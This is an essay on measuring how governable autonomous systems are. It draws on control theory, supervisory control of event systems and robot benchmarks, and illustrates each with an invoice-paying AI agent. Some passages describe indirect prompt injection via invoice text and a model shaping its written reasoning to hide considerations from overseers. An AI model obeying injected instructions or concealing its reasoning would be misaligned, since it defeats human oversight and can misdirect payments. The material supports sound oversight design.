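# Measuring the Governability of Autonomous Systems: Observability, Controllability and Auditability

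## What governability means and what measuring it requires

Governability is the degree to which those responsible for a system can know what it does, change what it does and establish afterwards what it did. The term is also used outside computing. In *Reconstructing Governability*, Song, Johnsen and Morrison call it an important concept in the political and environmental social sciences, and they study it in fisheries. The US military applied the term to artificial intelligence in 2020. By 2026 roboticists and writers on AI regulation were using it for autonomous systems, meaning machines and programs that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. They do not all mean the same thing by it, which matters a good deal for measurement.

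A company might use an AI agent, a language model with access to tools, to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, asks a manager for approval and then pays through the company's bank. It also keeps notes between invoices. Can the manager see what the agent is doing? Can she change what it is doing, for instance by stopping a payment it has already prepared? If a supplier complains a month later, can an auditor establish what the agent paid, who approved it and on what information? Even if the answer to all three questions was no, the agent could pay ten thousand invoices correctly and have an excellent success rate, but nobody could notice or repair its first mistake.

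### Definitions on offer

The best-known official definition of governability is one of five principles in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, recommended all five (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) in October 2019, and department officials briefed reporters on their adoption on 24 February 2020. Under "governable", the department commits to building AI that does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be "disengage[d] or deactivate[d]" by people when it shows unintended behaviour. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, emphasised the ability to switch a system off when he explained the term to reporters, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

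For the invoice agent, this means that something must detect a payment nobody intended and somebody must be able to switch the agent off. The principle does not cover milder corrections, such as withdrawing the agent's access to one bank account. The third question, what happened last month, falls partly under the separate principle "traceable", which calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Those mostly record how people built the system rather than what it did on a particular day. The department also did not specify how quickly detection or shutdown must work, so the principle is a commitment but provides no measure. Its text is now in a historical collection on the department's website.

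*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, defines governance as a measurable ability of a system while it is running. Such a system enforces limits on which of its capabilities it may use, keeps to policy when conditions change, recovers from failures without making them larger, keeps its constraints valid when its software or surroundings change, lets people override it in time, and leaves records that can be audited. The benchmark calls this ability "embodied governability" and scores it on seven dimensions.

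*Measuring the Governability of Autonomous Systems* separates governability from task success and from safety, which in most robot benchmarks means avoiding hazards. In its worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug that it cannot see. One planner opens a cabinet without the required permission from a supervisor, finds the mug and completes the task. Another asks for permission, waits 1.2 seconds for it, and then does the same. Both planners get the same task score, although only the second had permission. An invoice agent that pays a correct invoice without approval differs in the same way from one that pays it with approval.

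*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, defines a stricter condition for a single action, called "policy-constrained execution". The system must check the action against an explicit set of policies before carrying it out, and the action must stay open to observation and interruption until it ends. A single check beforehand is not enough. If the manager approves a payment at nine and the supplier's bank details change at five past, an agent that consulted its policy only at nine will pay into the wrong account.

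Montes (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, defines governability relative to a particular stakeholder and a particular domain of tasks, whereas the robotics definitions leave the stakeholder implicit. On his definition, a system is governable if that stakeholder can follow its consequential steps from the traces available to them, and can use the controls available to them to redirect it before it commits to anything irreversible. He treats governability as a matter of degree, and notes that a system may be highly governable for the company that deploys it and practically ungovernable for its users. The invoice agent would be governable to different degrees for its developer, the finance manager and the supplier waiting for money.

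arc42, a project that publishes guidance on documenting software architecture, defines governability as the degree to which an organisation can direct and control a system through policies. The organisation has to define, communicate, monitor and enforce those policies.

Other writers want a separate science of governability. Blumer, in an abstract on the indexing site Synapse Social, defines governability as "the sustained capacity to maintain legitimate and effective control" over autonomous systems as conditions change, and lists the fields a "Governability Science" would include, such as governability metrics, economics and failure science. The abstract builds on earlier work on a "governability gap", an idea originally recorded in *The Governability Gap under the EU AI Act* on the research repository Zenodo. The gap is the discrepancy between a system's formal compliance with the law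 and how governable it is in practice. *Governed Autonomous Infrastructure (GAI) The AETHELIS Ecosystem* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds terms such as "Governance Pressure", "Governance Drift" and "Operational Heat".

Of these papers, only the two on robotics report measurements. The abstracts of the governability-science preprints describe concepts and mention no data, and another Blumer paper, which the index traces to a Zenodo deposit, is described as "intentionally conceptual and implementation-independent". Montes's position paper also has no data. The claim that a growing governability gap warns of later failures to comply could well be true, and somebody could test it, but they would first need a way to measure the gap. The number of different terms is not very surprising, because governance itself has no single clear definition across the disciplines that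 study it, as Vaz and Abdala (2026) point out in *Governance Across Disciplines*.

The existing measurements come from simulation, and from one research group that also designs the kind of governance layer that scores well on its measures. For the benchmark, Qin and colleagues ran 125 scenarios in a household simulator with four planners, two of them simplified imitations of published robot systems. For the runtime layer, they ran 1,000 randomised trials, in which the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution. They set the probability that the simulated watcher catches each violation, at 0.60 on average, and prove in the same paper that under simple assumptions the detection rate must equal that average. They attribute the extra 1.3 points to violations that last long enough to give the watcher a second chance. The detection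 rate therefore mostly reflects the probabilities they chose, and does not show how often a watcher would catch a real robot's violations.

### Observability and controllability

Nearly every definition above relies on the terms "observable" and "controllable", or on closely related words, and those two terms mean different things in different fields.

In control theory, the mathematical study of how inputs steer a system, observability means that an observer can infer the system's state from its outputs. The state is the information about a system's present condition that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. Suppose the invoice agent has written itself a note: the manager approved this supplier once, so later invoices from the same supplier need no approval. Until the next such invoice arrives, the agent's outputs may match those of an agent without the note. If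 they do, an observer can't tell from the outputs that the two agents are in different states and will soon behave differently.

Software engineers, by contrast, usually call a system observable when it produces plentiful logs and traces of its operation, though such records are better called telemetry. The invoice agent's telemetry might run to thousands of lines a day and never include the note. Montes sets a standard between these two. He wants records good enough to reconstruct which component influenced a decision, which stored memories shaped the later steps, and where a person could have intervened, but he does not demand a full account of what goes on inside the model.

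Monitorability is narrower, and means how well a monitor, which may be a person or a second program, can detect one given property of a system's behaviour from what the monitor is shown. A monitor that looks only for unapproved payments does not need to reconstruct the rest of the agent's state. Its quality is measured by the rates at which it misses such payments and raises false alarms. The 61.3% above is a rate of this kind.

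In control theory, a system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it to any chosen state or output. The definition does not specify who supplies the inputs or whether the chosen state is a good one. For example, a fraudster can hide instructions in the text of an invoice and so get an agent to pay him. This shows that the agent can be steered, which is hardly the same as being under control. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and Montes counts it among the ways people lose control of a system.

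Human control is the ability of people to direct, override, correct or stop a system in time to matter. It is weaker than controllability in that a manager who can stop a payment does not need to be able to put the agent into any state she likes, but stronger in that the right person must be able to act in time. Montes observes that a system may be interruptible in name and still be hard to govern if it makes its decisive commitments before anyone can interrupt it. For example, a stop button might work only after the bank has received the payment order.

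Researchers who study language models also use "controllability" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean how far a model can control its own written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it for signs of trouble. A model with enough control over that text could, for example, leave out a consideration and still act on it. If the invoice agent could do this well, the manager would learn less from reading its reasoning. More controllability in this sense means less human control, so when a table lists a system's "controllability" as high, readers need to know who controls what before they can tell whether that is good or bad.

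### What a metric needs

A metric needs an object, the thing it describes. For the invoice agent, that could be the language model alone, the model with its tools and notes, or the whole arrangement, including the manager. The time it takes to stop a payment depends on the whole arrangement, including whether the manager is away at lunch, so a laboratory cannot measure it by testing the model alone. Qin and colleagues, in the benchmark paper, require every score to appear with a statement of which dimensions and settings the test covered, so that a robot that took only the basic tests does not seem to beat one that took them all.

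A metric also needs a scale, which limits what can be done with the results. Some questions have only yes-or-no answers, such as whether the agent can pay without approval. An ordinal scale, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", ranks cases without defining the distances between them. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as time and money do, so it makes sense to call one delay twice as long as another. The governability gap is hard to calculate because compliance is usually a yes or a no, while governability is a matter of degree. Subtracting one from the other requires putting both on a common scale.

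Assessors often average ordinal levels, which can reverse the true ranking. Suppose an assessor grades how quickly a manager can stop the invoice agent. Level 1 means within a day, level 2 within an hour, level 3 within ten minutes and level 4 within a minute. Company A gets level 4 for payments to existing suppliers and level 1 for payments to new ones, while Company B gets level 2 for both. A averages 2.5 and B averages 2, so A seems better governed. But if each company takes the longest time its levels allow, the average delay is about twelve hours at A and one hour at B. Averaging the levels treats every step as equal, although going from level 1 to level 2 cuts the longest allowed delay by 23 hours and going from level 3 to level 4 cuts it by nine minutes. Numbering the levels 1, 5, 6 and 7 would keep their order but give A an average of 4 and B an average of 5. Comparing each company's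 worst level avoids the problem, because A's worst level is below B's under any numbering that keeps the order.

Rates and times do not have this difficulty, but combining them into a single score still requires deciding how much each should count. The benchmark's composite score has 22 weights, which Qin and colleagues set equal by default. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated these weights.

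Measurement also requires a procedure that sets out what the testers do and how they decide whether the system passed. A procedure is reliable if repeating it, or giving it to other testers, yields about the same result. The benchmark does well here because a policy table marks each capability as allowed, forbidden or in need of review, and the correct response mostly follows from the table by rule, which leaves human judges little to disagree about. The drawback is that any mistake in the table affects every score, and the researchers want independent experts to check such tables in future.

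Construct validity is whether a score measures the concept it is named after, and a perfectly reliable score can lack it. If governability were measured only by the absence of unauthorised payments, an invoice agent that refused every invoice would get a perfect score, even though it never pays a legitimate one. To avoid rewarding blanket refusal, Qin and colleagues score correct permissions and successful recovery as well as violations. Even so, two of their four planners could not notice a human override and detected none, yet both scored a perfect 1.000 on "override integrity", so a reader who saw only that score would draw the wrong conclusion about them.

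Montes calls the same worry the strongest objection to his own proposal. The structural measures he recommends, such as maps of where control passes between components, are proxies for what he cares about, and thin or selective telemetry can make them misleading. He has no complete answer, but he would give this evidence less weight than tests of behaviour and of actual interventions.

How far these requirements can be met depends on what governability is, and there are four views on that. Control theorists work with mathematical properties of a system model. Given equations for how the system's state changes and what it outputs, they can prove whether an observer could recover the state or a controller could move the system to a chosen state.

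People who build benchmarks treat governability as a set of rates, such as how often a system obeys an override, and estimate them by running many trials. On this view, the quality of the estimates depends on which trials they choose.

In a view closer to auditing, governability depends on records and access. An outsider must be able to obtain enough trustworthy evidence to establish what the agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

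On the institutional view, which arc42's definition is already close to, governability belongs to the organisations around a system, and nobody can determine it by examining the system alone. Song and colleagues write of how fisheries "are made governable". On this view, the same invoice agent could be governable in one company and ungovernable in another that has given nobody the authority to stop a payment.

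## Observability and controllability in control theory

The mathematical view has the most exact definitions of the four. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (Kalman, 1960) defines observability and controllability as properties of a system's equations and gives a test for each. The tests take a fixed number of steps, and two engineers who agree on the equations will always get the same answer. That answer covers every possible sequence of inputs, whereas a benchmark covers only the trials somebody ran.

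### The two tests

The simplest version of the model describes a system at regular moments, such as once an hour:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t)$$

The state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, $u$ is the input that a controller chooses, and $y$ is the output that an observer can read. The matrix $A$ (a table of numbers) describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ describes how the input affects the state, and $C$ describes how the output depends on the state. The model is linear, so doubling the starting state and all the inputs doubles all later states and outputs.

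Suppose a house has a kitchen, an attic and one heater that can also cool. The state is the two temperatures, in degrees above the outdoor temperature. Each hour the kitchen keeps 90% of its difference from outdoors and the attic keeps 50%, and no heat passes between them. An input of $u$ changes the kitchen by $u$ degrees and the attic by $eu$ degrees, where $e$ depends on the width of the attic duct. So $A$ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and $B = (1, e)$.

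To test controllability, an engineer finds the rank of the columns $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$, which is the number of independent directions they span. Each column is the effect of an input some number of steps later. If the rank is $n$, inputs can drive the system to any state. If the rank is lower, allowing more steps does not make more states reachable, because once one column adds no new direction, no later column will, as Kalman proved.

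For the house, the columns are $(1, e)$ and $(0.9, 0.5e)$. They point in different directions unless $e = 0$, so the house passes the test for every other value of $e$. One heater can set two temperatures because the rooms lose heat at different rates. To warm the attic by one degree and leave the kitchen unchanged when $e = 1$, the controller first cools both rooms by 2.5 degrees. An hour later the kitchen is at −2.25 and the attic at −1.25, and heating both by 2.25 brings the kitchen to 0 and the attic to 1. This method would fail if the rooms lost heat at the same rate. Kalman gives much the same example, in which two identical components that share one input fail the test, however strongly the input acts on each.

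The observability test stacks the rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ and again requires rank $n$. Suppose the only thermometer shows the sum of the two temperatures. With the heater off, it reads 3 and then, an hour later, 2.3. Only starting temperatures of 2 degrees in the kitchen and 1 in the attic fit both readings. If both rooms kept 90% of their heat, the later reading would always be 90% of the earlier one, so the observer would learn nothing from it.

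Exchanging a system's inputs and outputs, transposing its matrices and reversing time produces its dual. A system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable, which Kalman called the Principle of Duality. A theorem about controllability therefore also provides a theorem about observability.

Kalman's work also gives a good reason to test for these two properties rather than others. He proved that a controller can return a system to rest from any starting state with a finite total error, however heavily the total weights late errors, if and only if the system is controllable. If the controller receives only the system's outputs, the system must also be observable.

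### Parts that nobody can steer or see

A system that is not fully controllable or observable can still be partly so. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that every linear system splits into four parts: one that is both controllable and observable, one that is only controllable, one that is only observable, and one that is neither. Any of these parts may be empty. Their sizes do not depend on the coordinates that the engineer uses to describe the state.

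His example is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, matched so that the circuit's resistance is constant. The input voltage drives the sum of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but this sum has no effect on the measured current. The difference between the flux and the charge affects the current, but the voltage cannot change that difference. If the difference starts at zero, the circuit looks from outside exactly like a plain resistor, even while the coil and the capacitor store energy.

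Kalman then proved that starting a system at rest, feeding it inputs and recording its outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. More tests of the same kind will never reveal the rest, which requires another sensor or input channel. An auditor of the invoice agent might therefore ask for the agent's stored notes instead of sending it another thousand invoices.

Full controllability is often more than a controller needs. A system is stabilizable if every part that the inputs cannot steer dies away by itself, and detectable if every part that the outputs do not reveal also dies away. With the duct closed, so that $e = 0$, the house fails the controllability test but is still stabilizable, because the attic loses half its temperature difference every hour. Now suppose the attic is filled with batteries that give off more heat as they get warmer, so that the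 difference grows by 10% an hour. With the duct closed, the controller cannot stop this growth, and if the thermometer does not cover the attic, nobody will notice it in time. So the controller only has to steer, and the observer only has to track, the parts that might grow if left alone.

Detectability requires the hidden parts of a system's state to fade. The invoice agent's note that a supplier needs no approval does not meet this requirement, because it neither grows nor fades.

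When inputs are limited, a controller must also act before a part of the state that grows by itself becomes too large. Kalman's 1960 paper notes that a controller with limited inputs can still bring back every state that does not grow by itself, but only a bounded set of those that do. If the duct is open and the heater can change the attic by at most one degree an hour, the controller can bring the attic back from 9 degrees but not from 11, because at 11 the attic gains 1.1 degrees an hour and the heater can offset only 1. The rank test ignores such limits, so the attic passes it at any temperature.

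### From yes or no to a degree

Kalman ended the 1960 paper by asking whether one could regard observability and controllability as "numeric quantities rather than just abstract properties". Viswanathan, Longman and Likins developed a "degree of controllability" for spacecraft so that a designer could rank placements of the actuators, the devices that apply force, even when every placement passed a yes-or-no test.

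The rank itself is a crude measure of how controllable a system is. *Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* scores each node of a network by how many dimensions of the state an input at that node alone can steer. The heater scores 2 out of 2 whether $e$ is 1 or 0.0001, even though it can barely warm the attic when $e$ is 0.0001.

A finer measure is the effort needed to reach a state. Engineers add up the squares of all the inputs and call the total energy, though it need not be energy in the physical sense. They then compute the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how strongly the inputs at each of $T$ steps can push the state in each direction:

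$$W_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} A^{\tau} B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^{\tau}$$

The least energy that takes the system from rest to a state $x_f$ in $T$ steps is $x_f^{\top} W_T^{-1} x_f$, where $W_T$ is the controllability Gramian. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, measure controllability by the worst case of this energy over target states of unit length, which is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian. Each eigenvalue measures how easily inputs move the state along the corresponding eigenvector.

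In the house, warming only the attic by one degree in two steps takes inputs of $-2.5/e$ and $2.25/e$, so the energy is $11.3/e^2$. That is about 11.3 at $e = 1$ and about 113,000 at $e = 0.01$, where the controller has to cool the kitchen by 250 degrees and then heat it by 225 to warm the attic by one. The house passes the rank test in both cases. Allowing more time lowers the minimum energy, which falls to about $1.4/e^2$ with unlimited time, so a degree of controllability also depends on the deadline.

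Because of duality, the same number appears when the task is to estimate the house's temperatures instead of controlling them. Suppose the thermometer adds the kitchen temperature to $e$ times the attic temperature, and each reading has a small random error. After two readings, the variance of the observer's estimate of the attic's starting temperature is $11.3/e^2$ times the variance of a single reading. At $e = 0.01$ the typical error in the estimate is about 336 times the thermometer's own, so the estimate is practically useless even though the attic temperature is formally observable.

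Researchers have proposed several ways to turn the Gramian into one number, and they can disagree badly. For the house, with two steps:

| Measure | What it describes | e = 1 | e = 0.01 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One over the smallest eigenvalue | Energy to move one unit in the hardest direction | 18.8 | 113,000 | No amount suffices |
| Trace of the inverse, divided by n | Average energy to move one unit, over all directions | 9.6 | 56,600 | No amount suffices |
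| Determinant | Grows with the area reachable on one unit of energy | 0.16 | 0.000016 | 0 |
| Trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) | Overall strength of the inputs' effect | 3.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Fully closing a nearly closed duct barely changes the trace, although it makes the attic impossible to steer. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that choosing inputs to maximise the trace does not guarantee controllability and often gives poor worst-case results. *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) defends the trace for large networks because their controllers rarely need to move the state in every direction. That seems reasonable if somebody has checked that the neglected directions do not matter, but the trace does not show whether they do.

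A large system can pass the rank test for controllability and still require an enormous amount of energy to steer. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a chain of $n$ nodes in which each passes half its value to the next, with an input only at the start. The chain passes the rank test at any length, but the worst-case energy is $4^{n-1}$, or about 262,000 for ten nodes and 275 billion for twenty. According to *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability* (2019), earlier work with brain models showed that brain networks are controllable from any single region, but that the energy required is very large.

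### What counts as one unit

The figure of 113,000 depends on measuring the attic in degrees. Suppose the engineer instead uses units of $e$ degrees, which are hundredths of a degree when $e = 0.01$. Then $B$ becomes $(1, 1)$, and the figure for moving the attic by one unit is 11.3 again, although the house and heater have not changed. The relevant figure is 113,000 if the attic is a bedroom, where a hundredth of a degree doesn't matter, and 11.3 if it houses an instrument that somebody has to adjust by hundredths of a degree. The degree of controllability therefore depends on the choice of unit, which is a judgment about what size of change matters.

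The eigenvalues of the Gramians change with the coordinates, and *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction* concludes from this that "we still lack unambiguous measures of controllability and observability". The yes-or-no answer to whether a system is controllable or observable does not have this problem, because it depends on rank, which a change of units never alters.

Some comparisons do not depend on the choice of units. A change of units multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every possible placement of the inputs, so the placement with the best determinant stays the same. *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a score based on volume, and gives an example in which rescaling the state changes the result for a score based on average energy.

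*Numerical methods for accurate computation of the eigenvalues of Hermitian matrices* (2020) shows that the Hankel singular values do not depend on the units of the state. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product of the controllability and observability Gramians, and they measure how strongly past inputs affect future outputs. If the thermometer shows the plain sum of the two temperatures and time is unlimited, the house has values of about 5.98 and 0.62 at $e = 1$, and about 5.27 and 0.007 at $e = 0.01$. The last figure is the same whether the engineer measures the attic in degrees or hundredths of a degree.

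The Hankel singular values still depend on the units of the inputs and outputs, however. At $e = 0.01$, a thermometer that weights the attic a hundred times as heavily as the kitchen brings the values back to 5.98 and 0.62. The engineer no longer has to choose a unit for attic temperature but must decide how much weight to give each output. I think this is an improvement for governance, because people can argue about visible outputs more easily than about hidden coordinates.

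### How many inputs does a network need?

In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied this theory to maps of real networks, including food webs, power grids, electronic circuits and gene regulation networks. Such maps show which nodes affect which others but rarely how strongly, so they used structural controllability. A network is structurally controllable if it passes the rank test for almost every choice of link strengths. They then calculated the minimum number of driver nodes, the nodes that must receive independent inputs for the whole network to be controllable.

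*Quantifying and Analyzing the Network Basis of Genetic Complexity* explains how Liu and colleagues count driver nodes, the nodes that need their own input. A node needs its own input if no other node affects it, or if the nodes that affect it also affect others, so that none is free to control it individually. For example, in a network where a hub affects ten other nodes and there are no other links, the hub needs an input because nothing affects it. It can control one of the ten individually, and the other nine need their own inputs, which makes ten driver nodes out of eleven. In the real networks that Liu and colleagues studied, driver nodes tended to be a substantial fraction of all nodes. The fraction was highest in sparse, uneven networks, and *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) gives gene regulation as an example.

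In a rival analysis, *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011; journal publication 2012), Cowan, Chastain and colleagues accepted the mathematics but rejected an assumption behind it. In the original model, a node's state stays constant without outside influence unless the map includes a link from the node to itself. In reality, molecules degrade, animals die and neurons return to their resting activity. Once each node has its own dynamics, a single input is enough to control essentially any network, whatever its pattern of links.

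In the network with a hub, if the ten followers have no dynamics of their own, they all add up the same signal from the hub, so their values stay in fixed proportion. If each follower's value decays at a different rate, one well-timed signal can set them all independently. The number of inputs needed to control the same network therefore falls from ten to one.

Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one input can control a real network "neither reasonable nor practical" and take it as evidence against using structural controllability in this way. They concede that ignoring the nodes' own dynamics may be fair when a controller acts much faster than the nodes' states decay. They argue that in practice it matters whether a system is almost uncontrollable, which the Gramian can show but a count of inputs cannot.

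They add that reaching a state is different from holding it. A controller can hold only as many quantities at chosen levels as it has independent inputs. The single heater can bring the attic to 1 degree and the kitchen to 0 for a moment, but an hour later the attic has cooled to half a degree, and reheating it also warms the kitchen.

The energy needed for control is a separate reason a network may need many inputs. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that controlling a stable network with symmetric links from a fixed number of nodes takes energy that grows exponentially with the size of the network. To keep the energy constant, the number of control nodes must grow in proportion to the network. Liu and colleagues may therefore have been right that many real networks need many inputs, although their count does not establish it.

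The count also depends on whether the model assigns state to nodes or to links. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) assigns it to links and finds that gene-regulation networks become "particularly easy to control", though they were among the hardest to control when state was assigned to nodes. I would therefore not treat either count as a property of the genes themselves.

### Beyond linear equations

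The dispute above was confined to linear models. Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, used models whose variables switch on and off by logical rules, including models of the cell cycle in yeast and of body segments in fruit flies. They found that methods based only on the pattern of links sometimes identified too few controlling variables and sometimes too many. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, ranked nodes by how likely they are to belong to a smallest set of drivers in the linear theory, and again by how well they can restore a nonlinear system after a collapse. The two rankings ran in opposite directions, since the linear theory favoured nodes with few links but nodes with many links mattered most for recovery.

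This objection dates back to the printed discussion of Kalman's 1960 paper, where the Soviet researcher Rozonoer argued that the two concepts are precise "only when applied to systems of a specific type", and Kalman largely agreed. The invoice agent is very different from such systems. In a linear system, an observer who knows the inputs can subtract their effect, so the choice of inputs doesn't affect what the outputs reveal about the state. By contrast, the agent's note about a trusted supplier shows up in its outputs only if an invoice from that supplier arrives. Researchers who study language models therefore tend to ask the narrower question of which outputs some prompt can produce. They cannot apply Kalman's tests directly where nobody knows a system's equations.

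## When a supervisor can enforce a rule

Many questions about the invoice agent concern only the order of a few events, such as whether the manager approved an invoice before the agent paid it, and can be answered without equations. Ramadge and Wonham developed a control theory for events in the 1980s. In this theory, a supervisor is a component that observes a system's events and can block some of them. The theory gives the exact conditions under which a supervisor can make the system follow a given rule. This is probably the closest existing result to a theorem about governability.

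### The theorem

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, describes systems whose state changes only when an event occurs, such as a machine breaking down or a packet arriving. The basic model records only the order of events, not their timing. A run is a string of events, and the set $L$ contains every string the system can produce, including unfinished runs.

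An engineer using the theory first decides which events the supervisor can block and which it can detect. Events it can block, such as the agent's call to the bank, are controllable, and the others, such as the manager's decision, are uncontrollable. Events it can detect are observable, and the rest are unobservable. For any string $s$ of events, $P(s)$ is what remains after deleting the unobservable ones, so the supervisor cannot distinguish two runs with the same $P(s)$.

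The rule takes the form of a specification $K$, the set of strings in $L$ that the rule permits. If $K$ contains a string, it also contains every earlier stage of that string. $K$ is controllable if no uncontrollable event can break the rule:

$$s \in K,\quad u \text{ uncontrollable},\quad su \in L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad su \in K$$

Here $su$ is the string $s$ followed by the event $u$. If a run has followed the rule so far, any possible next event that the supervisor cannot block must not break the rule.

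Lin and Wonham dealt with supervisors that do not see everything in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). $K$ is observable if runs that look the same never call for opposite decisions. For every controllable event $c$:

$$s, s' \in K,\quad P(s) = P(s'),\quad sc \in K,\quad s'c \in L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s'c \in K$$

As Tong and Cai restate in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a supervisor that permits exactly the strings in $K$ exists if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable. Neither condition implies the other.

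Both conditions are necessary. If $K$ is not controllable, some uncontrollable event can break the rule, and the supervisor cannot block it. If $K$ is not observable, the supervisor must make the same decision in two situations that require different ones. The conditions are also sufficient, because the supervisor can enforce the rule by blocking a controllable event whenever the event would break the rule in some run consistent with its observations. Controllability ensures that no uncontrollable event can break the rule, and observability ensures that the supervisor never blocks an event the rule permits.

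The two properties share their names with Kalman's, but they concern whether a system can keep to one set of strings rather than whether it can reach every state. They also require much less knowledge of the system. An engineer can let $L$ contain every order in which the invoice agent could call its tools, however unlikely, without knowing how the language model inside it makes decisions. A supervisor that enforces the rule under that assumption will still enforce it if the company replaces the model with another that has the same tools.

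### An amendment after approval

Suppose a supplier can amend an invoice after the manager has approved it, and the company forbids payment after such an amendment. The four events are request, approve, amend and pay. The agent's own calls, request and pay, are controllable, but approve and amend are uncontrollable because they are decisions by people. The supervisor observes every event except amend, because the supplier edits the invoice in a shared folder that the supervisor does not monitor.

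Two complete runs are possible, "request, approve, pay" and "request, approve, amend, pay", and the rule forbids only the second. $K$ is controllable because the supervisor can block payment, the only step that can break the rule. But $K$ is not observable. The supervisor should allow payment after "request, approve" and block it after "request, approve, amend", yet it sees only "request, approve" in both cases. Any supervisor with the same information, however clever, must either block all payments, including legitimate ones, or allow all payments, including forbidden ones.

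The company could fix this by making amendments visible to the supervisor, for example by having the folder send it a notice of every edit. The supervisor can then tell the two runs apart and block payment only after an amendment, provided the notice arrives before the agent tries to pay.

Alternatively, the company could bind each approval to the content of the invoice. The approval would include a digest, a short code that changes whenever the invoice's text changes. The software that sends the payment would compute the digest again, which makes "pay the approved text" and "pay some other text" different events. The supervisor can then always allow the first and block the second, without having to find out whether the invoice was amended. This repair seems more robust because it does not depend on a notice that may arrive late or not at all.

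Neither repair helps if the supervisor can't block the payment. Suppose the bank pays automatically some time after the manager's approval. Payment is then uncontrollable, and a payment after "request, approve, amend" can break the rule even if the supervisor saw the amendment. $K$ therefore fails the controllability condition. More logging wouldn't fix this, so the company needs a way to cancel a payment.

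### The largest enforceable part

When a supervisor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it can still enforce a stricter one. *A Relaxed Framework for Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2015) explains that if the supervisor sees everything, there is always a best choice, which is the largest controllable subset of $K$. This subset exists because a union of controllable sets of strings is also controllable, so all the controllable subsets of $K$ can be combined into one.

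An engineer can find the largest enforceable part of a rule by working backwards from the violation. If the bank pays automatically, a forbidden payment could follow the sequence "request, approve, amend", so the supervisor must prevent that sequence. It cannot block the amendment or the approval, so it must block the request. The largest enforceable part of the rule is then that the agent never asks for approval. If the company could lock invoices against editing once the manager approves them, the amendment would become controllable and the agent could get every invoice paid.

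| Can it see amendments? | Can it block amendments? | Can it block payments? | What the supervisor can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The rule exactly |
| No | No | Yes | No payments at all |
| Yes | No | No | No requests for approval |
| Yes | Yes | No | Payment of every approved invoice, with no later amendments |
| No | Yes | Yes | Either no amendments after approval or no payments |

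The agent and the rule are the same in every row, and only the sensors and controls the company has built around the agent differ.

The rule in the last row has no largest enforceable part. The supervisor can lock every approved invoice and allow payment, or leave invoices open and block payment. Each policy is safe on its own, but together they permit everything the original rule permits, and no supervisor can enforce that rule without seeing amendments. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) describes the general problem that the union of two observable sets need not be observable.

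Engineers often replace observability with a stronger property called normality, because a largest normal part always exists. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) points out that normality prevents the supervisor from blocking any event it cannot observe. In the last row of the table, this rules out locking the invoices, so the largest normal part is the policy under which nobody is paid. The paper proposes a less strict property that generally permits more, but it makes no difference in this example.

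Designers can also require the system to be nonblocking, which rules out supervisors that refuse everything. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, a system is nonblocking if every run can still end in a completed task.

Computing a supervisor can take a long time. For the basic problems, Ramadge and Wonham report that the time grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system. If an invoice can be in six states (waiting, requested, approved, amended, correctly paid and wrongly paid), ten independent invoices have about 60 million combinations. An engineer can often avoid this by supervising each invoice separately, but not if a rule connects the invoices, such as a limit on their total.

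### Enforcing, monitoring and diagnosing

Security researchers have studied a similar question for monitors that can stop a program at any step. As Ray recounts in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Schneider showed in 2000 that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing afterward can undo it. The amendment rule is a safety property, but "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not, because the confirmation could still come no matter how long the company has waited.

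Ray proves a related result for gates that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they take effect. No such gate can enforce the confirmation rule without interfering with runs that follow it. Once the agent has paid, the gate can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that the supplier would have confirmed. A monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but this doesn't help much if the supplier confirms a payment only after receiving it.

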